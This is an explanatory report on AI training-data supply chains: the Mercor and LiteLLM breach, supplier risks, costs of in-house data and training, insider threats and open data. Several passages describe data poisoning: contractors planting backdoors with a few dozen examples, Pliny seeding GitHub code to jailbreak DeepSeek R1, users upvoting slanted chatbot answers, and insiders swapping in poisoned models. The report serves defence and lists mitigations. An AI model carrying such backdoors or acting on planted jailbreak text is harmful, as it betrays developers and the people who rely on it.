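A data supplier is a named company with a contract, so a buyer can sue it or stop paying if it sells poisoned data. A supplier that depends on a handful of customers would also lose most of its business if one of them discovered the poisoning. In contrast, anyone can tamper with web data by leaving a comment on a page or buying an expired domain, usually without giving a real name.

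The workers aren't anonymous either, at least to the supplier. Mercor interviews applicants, partly with AI, and plaintiffs in a lawsuit against it say that it collects background checks. An attacker would have to apply, pass the screening and get onto a suitable project.

Bought data also arrives as a finished file, which nobody can change later by editing a website. The buyer can store it, record its hash and read a sample before using it.

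These advantages mostly apply to post-training, since most pretraining text still comes from the web.

### The Mercor breach

The attack reached Mercor through two pieces of free software, first Trivy and then LiteLLM. Trivy scans code for security flaws, and LiteLLM is a library that attackers altered in early 2026 to steal users' passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built a new version, without specifying which version of Trivy to use. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that a tampered Trivy probably ran during a scan and read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

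On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, attackers used those passwords to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, and a second one soon after. Dholakia and Jaff say the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. But according to an alert from NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, PyPI blocked them at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. People download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). At that rate, even 40 minutes would cover about 90,000 downloads, though many would have been older, safe versions.

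An automatically written summary, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), counts more than 2,500 affected organisations.

Mercor was one of them. Mercor told its contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, then claimed responsibility for the theft. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed the breach to Fortune on 2 April but didn't answer specific questions about the gang's claims.

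| | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken | Personal data, with no total given | Lapsus$: up to four terabytes. Lawsuits and hackers' claims break this down into source code, a user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, and no employees | A class action: more than 40,000 people |
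| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Press reports: possibly the instructions for labelling data, the rules for selecting it, and training strategies |

The two accounts of how many people were affected may both be right, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The amount of data is harder to judge, because the gang gains by exaggerating it and Mercor gains by playing it down. TechCrunch saw samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. These make a theft likely but don't show how much was taken.

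Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete and that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. This seems inconsistent with Meta's pause, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. The pause was still in force in late July, according to 茄子. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has now ended the work after a security review.

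PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April. Some go beyond the breach and accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers, sharing the results with clients, and training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it obeys the law.

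The breach did little visible damage to the company's business. Foody says growth sped up over the six months to November, and the company now has more than 100 customers.

### Several rivals, one supplier

AI companies keep their training methods secret from one another, but a supplier has to know part of them to do its job. If a lab orders 5,000 graded answers about tax law, the order reveals where its model is weak, and the grading instructions describe the behaviour the lab wants. A supplier that serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google holds such orders from all three, so one break-in can expose them all.

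Secrets can also get out without a break-in. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale within days, though OpenAI said that it was already winding down the work and that Scale had supplied only a small part of its data. Three months later Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a Scale manager had copied more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files while in touch with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025).

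Mercor presents some sharing as a selling point. Foody writes of its work for labs and for other companies that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A buyer might reasonably ask what Mercor learns from the buyer's projects and who benefits.

Suppliers can also sell the same data to several customers. Micro1 does this with some of its ready-made datasets, according to Inc. Russia's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. A poisoned example in such a dataset would reach every buyer, much as one in a popular public dataset would reach its users.

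Customers are also exposed to risks from the supplier's own suppliers. Mercor's customers had no say in which scanner LiteLLM ran, and most of them probably didn't know that Mercor used LiteLLM. After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began replacing long-lived passwords, but attackers got in again on 21 October 2026. This time the project's own system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, according to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026). Anyone who relied on a valid signature would have accepted it.

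### Careless and dishonest workers

The Mercor breach was a theft, which doesn't change what a model learns. A contractor could change what a model learns by supplying bad examples, such as answers that turn harmful after a certain phrase or a practice task whose scoring program rewards a dangerous shortcut.

In fine-tuning experiments, between a few dozen and about a thousand poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If 20 people each write 100 of the 2,000 examples the landlords' software company buys, one dishonest writer could plant a backdoor that needs only a few dozen. Someone who only marks the better of two answers has less power, because an attack on that kind of data failed when less than about 5% of it was poisoned. If more than 20 graders shared the work equally, each would handle less than 5% of the data.

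Carelessness by paid data suppliers is much better documented than sabotage. *Feeding the machine* reports that Edwin Chen founded Surge AI after receiving badly mislabelled data at Google, Twitter and Facebook from vendors whose workers earned very little. Chen has an interest in criticizing these vendors because he sells a more expensive alternative, but low pay per item does reward speed.

Workers also paste in AI output. In 2023 researchers at the Swiss university EPFL paid 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. These were low-paid general workers, and the rate among Mercor's lawyers and doctors could be very different. Models write far better now than in 2023, so a reviewer is less likely to notice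 AI-written text.

Text pasted from an AI model may repeat that model's mistakes, and the buyer didn't choose the model. Experiments have also shown that one model's preferences can pass to another through text that looks harmless. But if a supplier is open about using AI, the buyer can ask which models it used. Snorkel AI, another supplier, has its experts design tasks and grading rules while AI does much of the checking. Its chief executive expects that all valuable training data will need both people and AI, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026).

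Catching contractors who paste in answers requires monitoring their work, which creates new risks. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that the stolen data included screenshots of contractors' computers, interview recordings, and facial data.

There seems to be no public case of a contractor deliberately poisoning a customer's data. That is weak reassurance, because a well-made backdoor looks like ordinary work and neither suppliers nor AI companies have much reason to disclose one. Some working conditions could also make contractors resentful. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes long shifts, contracts that end without warning, and contractors who say that Mercor dismissed them and then offered them other work at lower pay. It also reports that contractors don't know whose AI they are training. This makes it harder to target one company, though it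 wouldn't stop someone willing to sabotage any of them.

The March intruder could in principle have changed data as well as copied it. Mercor did not mention a check for altered examples in its June announcement or its letter to contractors.

### What a buyer can ask for

Mercor's contracts with AI companies aren't public, so some customers may already have had several of the following terms.

| Term or check | What it would have changed at Mercor |
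|---|---|
| Contractors work on the buyer's own computer systems | Probably the most. Mercor says that many customers do this and that it limited the harm to them |
| The supplier deletes files soon after delivery | Less to steal from finished projects, but no protection for current ones |
| The supplier fixes its software versions and waits several days before installing new ones | Would have kept out both malicious versions, which PyPI removed the same day |
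| Access keys expire within hours | Could have shortened the intruder's six days of access |
| A yearly security audit | Might have found the habit of installing new versions at once, but not the malicious version itself |
| The supplier reports a breach within a fixed number of days | Wouldn't have prevented anything, but customers could have changed shared passwords sooner |
| A signed list of hashes with each delivery | Would reveal later changes to delivered files, unless the intruder also had the signing key |
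| Each example carries a code for its writer, and a second person redoes a sample | No effect on the theft. Lets a buyer find and remove one bad worker's examples |
| No resale, and a right to leave if a competitor buys into the supplier | No effect on the theft. Deals with the problems at Micro1 and Scale AI |

Mercor has since audited its outside software, begun changing its access keys regularly and added round-the-clock monitoring. Dholakia and Jaff plan a waiting period before LiteLLM's own updates. Such a wait also delays urgent security fixes, so a supplier needs a way to exempt them.

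Codes that identify who wrote each example are most useful against deliberate poisoning. A reviewer who finds three strange answers in 2,000 would normally correct them. If the codes show that all three came from one person, the buyer can discard everything that person wrote, including the examples that look fine.

A large AI company can insist on all of this, but a ten-person firm will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The landlords' software company can still remove tenants' names, addresses and phone numbers from the few hundred repair requests before sending them, so that a breach at the supplier exposes much less. The company can also ask whether anyone else will receive its 2,000 examples, and request the writer codes, which should take the supplier little extra work if it already tracks who wrote what for payment.

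## What does it cost to do the work in-house?

Collecting, curating or storing data in-house, or training a base model, can cost anywhere from a few dollars to hundreds of millions. Computing is the easiest part to price, because anyone can rent a GPU, the type of processor used for training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) calculate the cost of their own work at Ai2 using a price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU.

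### Collecting text

The cheapest way to collect pretraining text is to use Common Crawl's free copies of the web. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives no price for running a crawler at scale, but says it takes significant resources and expertise.

A research institute can manage a narrower crawl. Ai2 ran its own crawler, mainly on academic websites and paper repositories, and collected 238 million PDF documents. It configured the crawler to follow the sites' crawling rules and avoid paywalled pages. After cleaning, about 100 million documents remained. They made up 13.6% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, while Common Crawl made up about three quarters.

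Developers have to license or buy text that isn't free on the web. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) lists licensing deals between AI companies and The Atlantic, Vox Media, Wiley, Reddit and others, but not their prices. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic emailed major publishers about licences in spring 2024, then let the talks lapse. The company instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Tech Brew (2026) puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars, or very roughly $10 a book.

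The most thorough way to avoid outsiders' text would be to pay people to write all of it. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what that would cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They argue that AI companies should pay the people whose writing they train on, and they kept the estimate low on purpose so that nobody could accuse them of inflating it. They ignored the quality of the text. They assumed that a writer types 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

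cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

By this formula, paying someone to write a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. Paying people to write a model's training text would usually have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also compared these costs with the revenues of ten AI developers. For eight of them, one dataset would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three it would have cost more than a full year's revenue.

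The real price would be much higher than the formula's estimate. The formula gives $85,560 for the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. Ai2 pretrained the larger Olmo 3 model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or some 4 trillion words. Producing that many words would cost about $9 billion by the formula and more than $3 trillion at Britannica's cost per word.

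Whether AI companies owe authors such sums is disputed. Kandpal and Raffel themselves present the counterargument that a programmer who earns a raise because of something learned from a blog post doesn't owe the blogger a share. The formula also measures the cost of replacing the text, which may be far more than its authors could sell it for. But replacement cost is the right measure for a developer who might commission text instead of using the web, and it is too high to make that practical for pretraining. Better data would reduce the amount needed. In one of Penedo's tests, a small model trained on carefully selected pages reached the same knowledge score with about a tenth as much text. A tenth of $9 billion is still hundreds of times what Ai2 spent on computing.

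A cheaper option for developers who mainly want to avoid copyright claims is to use text whose owners allow anyone to reuse it. Public collections of such text hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words. But the text differs a lot from ordinary web pages, and researchers are still working out how to train good models on it.

### Curating

Raw web pages need a lot of cleaning. Penedo and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, documented how they built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl collections:

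1. They extracted the text from the saved pages themselves, because Common Crawl's ready-made text files contain too many menus and other clutter.
2. They removed adult websites, pages that weren't in English, and repetitive or low-quality pages. This left about 36 trillion tokens.
3. They removed near-identical pages within each collection, which left 20 trillion.
4. They removed pages with other signs of poor quality, such as placeholder text or mostly very short lines, which left 15 trillion.

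The team used much of its computing to find out which steps help. It trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and compared their scores. This took about 80,000 GPU hours, or $160,000 at Ai2's rate.

One of these tests showed that the team had made a mistake by first taking the obvious step of removing duplicates across all 96 collections at once, which left only 4 trillion tokens. In a collection from 2013, the remaining pages were full of advertisements and lists of keywords, and a model trained on the discarded pages did better than one trained on those the team kept. Good pages probably stay online for years and appear in many collections, so this method removes them from the older ones.

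The team spent another 6,000 GPU hours ($12,000) rating every page for educational value. A small model trained on the highest-rated pages (1.3 trillion tokens) scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on the full dataset.

Ai2 threw away even more for Dolma 3. It started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl pages and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about 1.2% of the original number. To decide how much of each topic to include, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared the results.

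These computing figures leave out the CPUs used for extraction and duplicate removal, as well as salaries, which probably cost more. The FineWeb paper has eight authors. Eight engineers earning $200,000 each would cost $1.6 million for a year of curation work, about nine times the GPU bill. The *Olmo 3* paper has 67 authors, though many worked on other parts of the model.

Hugging Face and Ai2 publish their datasets and the programs that curate them, so other developers can skip most of this expense. Those developers then have to trust Hugging Face's or Ai2's choices, although they can read how the filters work.

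### Storing

Storage is cheap. At $23 a month per terabyte, a common list price for cloud storage, the 36.5 terabytes of cleaned web text behind Dolma 3 would cost about $10,000 a year. The nearly two petabytes that Hugging Face reserves for Ai2 would cost about $550,000 a year. But whoever stores the data also becomes responsible for its contents, and this responsibility can cost far more.

Anthropic's copyright case is the most expensive example so far. Before buying printed books to scan, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and planned to "store everything forever". In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic had bought the printed books and didn't share the digital copies.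 But he rejected the library of pirated copies, even for books that Anthropic later bought.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, around 300 times the price of a used copy. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The company says it trained none of its commercially released models on those files. If so, it paid the settlement for downloading and keeping data it never used in those models.

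Other developers can't rely on this outcome. The ruling came from one trial judge, and dozens of other AI copyright cases are pending. The settlement doesn't prevent authors from suing Anthropic over what Claude writes, or over anything the company has done since August 2025. To comply with an order to destroy files, a developer also needs records good enough to find every copy of a particular book in its backups and old training sets.

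The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to have a legal basis for holding personal data, and in many cases people can ask a company to delete their data. Personal data is hard to filter out automatically because the same details, such as a person's name and employer, can be harmless in a research paper but private in a bank statement. Ai2 therefore had language models judge what type of document each PDF was and whether its author had meant it for the public. This filtering removed 4.9% of the PDFs, or about 8 million.

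The landlords' software company may receive tenant requests that mention a child's asthma as well as an address. Once a model has learned from a request, deleting the request from storage won't remove it from the model's weights, so the company should take out such details before training.

Image collections can also contain pictures of child sexual abuse, which are a crime to possess in most countries. The researchers who examined LAION-5B avoided looking at the pictures by comparing fingerprints of its images with databases of known abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, they found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008. The suspected cases make up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries, so a developer who looked through a few thousand images would almost certainly have found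 none. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking every image against the known lists when a dataset is first collected. Cleaning a dataset afterwards is much harder if no central organisation holds the images.

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for child abuse material before training its models. Amazon reports that the scan flagged 1,098,047 items, which the company removed and reported to NCMEC, the US organisation that receives such reports. People then reviewed the flagged items and found that 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon withdrew those reports, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases.

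NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026), published before this correction, describes a problem that the correction doesn't remove. Child safety officials complained that Amazon hadn't told them where the images came from, information investigators need to find victims and perpetrators. Amazon said it had got the data from outside sources and had no useful details of its origin. It has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images. A developer that records the address of every file as it collects it could include those addresses in its first report.

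### Training a base model

The cost of training depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports the processor hours used to train a model with fewer than a billion weights, and Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the cost of training two larger models.

| Model | Computing cost | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1, under 1 billion weights | About $77,000 | 38,600 GPU hours at $2 |
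| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | About $430,000 | 5.9 trillion tokens at the measured training speed, with no interruptions and no post-training |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights | $2.75 million | 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including post-training and testing |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | GPU hours at market rates |
| Most expensive training run by July 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Estimated hardware and energy costs |

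The last row comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by Epoch AI. These estimates show a roughly tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

The price of one training run leaves out most of what a leading developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. In Epoch AI's study of leading models, salaries made up 29% to 49% of development costs and energy only 2% to 6%. Ai2's $2.75 million is likewise only the price of applying a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models. A company that follows a published recipe avoids many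 of these experiments, but it still needs people who can keep a thousand GPUs running. Crashes and other faults slowed Ai2's run.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model is far cheaper. Suppose the landlords' company has 42,000 examples (the public dataset plus those it bought) averaging 300 tokens each, and trains the model on them three times, for a total of about 38 million tokens. Ai2's software trained its 7-billion-weight model at 7,700 tokens a second per GPU. At that speed, the job would take one GPU less than an hour and a half and cost about $3. A small team would probably use slower software and need several attempts, but it should still spend less than $100.

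Large developers also post-train on much more data and try many settings. For the 32-billion-weight model, Ai2 tried four settings for the first stage of post-training, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours each time. The four runs cost about $74,000 in total.

### How good is a home-made model?

Ettinger and colleagues compared several base models on the same tests. The makers of Olmo 3, Gaperon and Apertus trained their models from scratch and published the training data. Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen 2.5 but keeps its training data secret. The table gives average scores out of 100 on groups of tests that Ai2 used while developing Olmo 3, then scores on two individual tests that it set aside until after the release.

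| Tests | Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | Gaperon (24 billion) | Apertus (70 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 20.7 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| Programming | 39.7 | 19.4 | 23.3 | 48.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 56.2 | 70.0 | 82.2 |
| Mathematics, set aside | 29.6 | 28.3 | 20.1 | 40.7 |
| Programming, set aside | 21.8 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 40.3 |

On the first group of tests, Olmo 3 nearly matches Qwen in mathematics and is 8 to 9 points behind in programming. On the tests that Ai2 set aside, the gaps are 11 and 18 points. The first group probably overstates Olmo's ability, since Ai2 used those tests to make decisions about its data. But nobody outside Alibaba can check whether Qwen's training data contained test questions. Gaperon and Apertus did much worse than either, so a team can pay for its own base model and end up with one clearly weaker than a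 free download.

Olmo did better after post-training. In December 2025 its reasoning version scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's newer Qwen 3 of the same size. But it was behind in programming (83.3 against 90.2) and on hard science questions (57.5 against 67.3). A company that uses downloaded models can switch when a better one appears, but one that trains its own has to pay for another run to keep up.

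Fine-tuning can also improve a downloaded model a great deal. DeepSeek trained V3 itself, but it made a smaller reasoning model by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on answers from R1, its larger model. The smaller model scored 56.3 on the 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 13.4 for Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen 2.5. But it scored about 3 points lower on one test of following exact instructions and about 13 points lower on another. Thinking Machines also relies on other developers' models for Tinker, while Ai2 trains its own, partly so that researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to its data.

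### Two budgets

The table shows what each choice costs the landlords' software company and a leading laboratory. The software company's staff time costs $50 an hour, the top of the range that Kandpal and Raffel cite for data work. The base model it stores has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes.

| Choice | Ten-person company | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | About $5 a year for the base model and datasets | About $1.4 million a year for 12 monthly Common Crawl collections, uncompressed |
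| Curating | $2,000 to read the 2,000 bought examples; $40,000 to read all 40,000 public messages as well | About $170,000 of GPU time for a pipeline like FineWeb's, plus a team of engineers |
| Collecting | $25,000 to write 2,000 examples, at 15 minutes each; $525,000 to write all 42,000 | Tens of millions of dollars for printed books, plus a crawler |
| Training the base model | About $430,000 for 7 billion weights, before salaries | About $500 million a year for final training runs, going by OpenAI in 2024 |
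| Fine-tuning or post-training | Under $100 | Included in the research budget, about $5 billion in OpenAI's case |

The company can easily afford to store its files, read its bought examples and fine-tune a model. Writing the 2,000 examples itself would take 500 hours, or more than a week of everyone's time. The company could do that, but it would be cheaper to use the repair requests that already pass through its software. When a landlord corrects a drafted reply, the correction provides a new training example at almost no cost. The company would need permission to use it and would have to remove the tenant's details.

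The company can't realistically train its own base model. The computing alone would cost about half the annual payroll for its ten employees, none of whom is likely to know how to run such a project. The model would probably be worse than one the company could download for free. Even writing all 42,000 examples in-house would take one person almost six years.

The first four rows are routine expenses for the laboratory. It also buys examples from suppliers. If the eight largest buyers accounted for equal shares of the suppliers' combined sales of about $8 billion, each would spend about $1 billion a year, twice what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. But the laboratory can't afford to pay people to replace the text it gets from the web. Claude Opus 5 had more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its training data, and by Kandpal and Raffel's formula that much writing would cost at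 least $16 billion, even if the writers typed without stopping to think.

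## Is in-house data safer?

A developer who does the work in-house depends on fewer outside parties. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security examine where an attacker could interfere with an AI system, from planning to daily use. For training data and pretrained models, they say the safest option is "not to rely on data or models furnished by other parties".

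### Why the German researchers prefer in-house work

A programmer can read ordinary software to find out what it does, but nobody can read the weights of a large neural network like this. Berghoff and colleagues argue that people can therefore notice an attack on a model only when the model behaves wrongly, and a backdoor causes no wrong behaviour until its trigger appears. Developers have to prevent tampering while they collect the data and train the model. If they collect the data themselves, they have more control over who touches it, which can make attacks much harder. They can't be sure that nobody tampered with someone else's dataset before they got it, even if it comes from a trusted source. Newer detectors find some backdoors by examining weights, but they miss enough that the argument still holds.

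The researchers acknowledge that many developers can't follow this advice. Some lack the computing power and expertise to train a base model, or the money and staff to collect data. Others get whole datasets from abroad because of privacy laws. As a fallback, the researchers recommend documenting where everything came from and protecting it with hashes and signatures at every step. They also accept data that a trustworthy party has certified.

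Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that developers should ideally collect and label data in a controlled, safe environment, but that not everyone can afford to. Smith and Ingram (2025) say in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations use public or commercial datasets for this reason.

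The German article mostly discusses image recognition, with traffic signs as its main example. A carmaker could send out its own cars to photograph every sign, but no developer could write the trillions of words a language model needs. The advice is therefore much easier to follow for a narrow task than for a general one.

### Which threats does in-house work remove?

If a developer makes its own data and models, nobody on a hub can swap the files, no publisher can withdraw the data, and the developer never has to open a stranger's pickle file. A break-in like the one at Mercor can't expose the developer's orders, because there is no supplier to break into.

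But a developer can get most of this protection by downloading an outside file once, checking it, converting it to a format that can't run code, and using only the stored copy. In-house work also lets the developer know who wrote the examples, unless the examples come from the web.

In 2020 Berghoff and colleagues thought the chance of an attacker tampering with public data in a targeted way might be very small, and they advised developers to concentrate on protecting the data during extraction and transfer. The later experiments with expired domains, Wikipedia edits and comment sections make that view look too optimistic. A private crawler helps against attacks that depend on timing, because outsiders don't know when it will visit a page. Cinà and colleagues also suggest varying the times and places of collection. But a comment that stays on a page for months will reach a private crawler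 as easily as it reaches Common Crawl.

DeepSeek trains its own base models, but someone without access to its computers may have poisoned one of them. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code on GitHub that DeepSeek later used to train R1, and users could then exploit this to get past the model's safeguards. The source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

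Data from a company's own users also comes from outsiders. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations, and users taught it offensive statements. Banerjee and Aarne describe a less obvious method, in which people coax a chatbot into slanted answers and give those answers a thumbs up, hoping that the developer trains on the ratings. The landlords' software company would run a similar risk if it trained on landlords' corrections to its drafted replies. A landlord who kept marking broken heating as not urgent could teach the model to do the same for other landlords' tenants. The company could limit how many examples it takes from any one landlord.

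Some developers do only the post-training in-house. This protects them from bad post-training data but not from a backdoor already in the base model. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, for example, survived clean post-training. To avoid using someone else's base model, developers would have to pretrain their own, probably on web text.

### Insiders

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access to a developer's systems. Working in-house reduces the number of people who could tamper with a model, because publishers and suppliers have insiders too. But the developer's own staff can do more damage than most outsiders.

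Banerjee and Aarne explain that an outsider who plants text on the web can't control whether it gets through the filters or whether the developer uses it, while an employee can read the filters and write examples that will pass. They also think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than web data, because companies expect attacks to come from outside, but they offer no measurements to support this. If they are right, checks are weakest in post-training, where an attacker needs the fewest examples.

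ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, made the best-known accusation of sabotage. TechNode (2024) reports that it sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. He repeatedly denied involvement. The company said the tampering affected one research project but no official projects or other business.

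Legal experts told the Chinese press that the sum probably reflected direct losses such as wasted computing power. A team tends to notice this kind of damage because training visibly goes wrong. Someone planting a backdoor would want training to go well, so the known case of disruption is little evidence of how often insiders try something subtler.

Insiders have also stolen information. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI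 arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers acknowledge they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

Some precautions still make an insider's job harder. Cinà and colleagues recommend three:

- Only authorised people can change training data.
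- The developer monitors its systems for signs of an attack.
- A log records who changed which examples, so that the developer can trace bad ones to a person and remove that person's access.

The German researchers also suggest background checks for people who work on sensitive systems, and spot checks of labels. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an insider who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. A developer can detect this by signing every saved version of the model during training and checking the signatures at each stage. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that executives can often override security controls, so a rule that two people must approve each change would have to apply to executives too.

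### Accidental exposure

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from the company's cloud storage. The link mistakenly gave access to the entire storage account. It exposed 38 terabytes of private files, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the error. The files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

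The link also allowed anyone to overwrite files. The models were in a format that could run code, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and attacked anyone who downloaded them through Microsoft's page. Administrators had little chance of noticing, because the storage account still looked private and Microsoft's cloud service kept no record when someone created such a link.

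The link stayed public for almost three years. Microsoft (2023) says its own scanner had found it, but the company mistook the warning for a false alarm. Microsoft blocked the link two days after Wiz reported it and found no exposure of customer data. Neither company reports that anyone misused the link.

Later cases show that such mistakes are common. In 2025 Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined 50 leading private AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working passwords or access keys on GitHub. One key gave access to about 1,000 private models, and others exposed the training data of many private models. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings never reached the companies or got no reply. Wiz sells security services and has an interest in alarming results, but it verified the leaked keys.

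In March 2026 a configuration mistake at Anthropic left about 3,000 internal files open to the public. According to Morris in *Anthropic Security Lapse Exposes Unreleased AI Model Details*, the files included draft blog posts, images and details of an unreleased model. Anthropic said the mistake didn't involve customer data or its AI systems.

Attackers could also change the training data they find in exposed databases, according to a researcher at the security company UpGuard cited in Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024).

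Private data, such as tenants' requests, patients' records or specially written examples, is also a more attractive target than a copy of a public dataset, which a thief could download for free. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who gets into a company's systems often has more practical ways to harm its AI than the mathematical attacks that researchers study.

Tampering is also harder to detect in private data. Many people hold copies of a popular public dataset, so a developer who suspects tampering can compare hashes with any of them. For private data, the developer has only its own list of hashes, and an intruder who changes the data may be able to change the list too. The developer should keep a copy of the list where the people and programs with access to the data can't reach it.

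### The case for open data

Supporters of open data think that more secrecy would make AI less trustworthy. In June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, brought together 30 people who build or study open datasets. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman et al., 2025) sets out the group's case. Outsiders can examine open data, which helps them hold developers to account. Other teams can repeat the work and improve on it. Small developers can build on a shared base, so a handful of companies don't control the field. Baack and colleagues also say that little is known about the data behind the most popular commercial models, partly because companies fear copyright lawsuits.

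Good evidence supports the argument about outside scrutiny. Waight and colleagues could count Chinese state articles in CulturaX because the dataset is public, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for OpenAI's data. *Instella* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, points out that outsiders also need public data to check for contamination.

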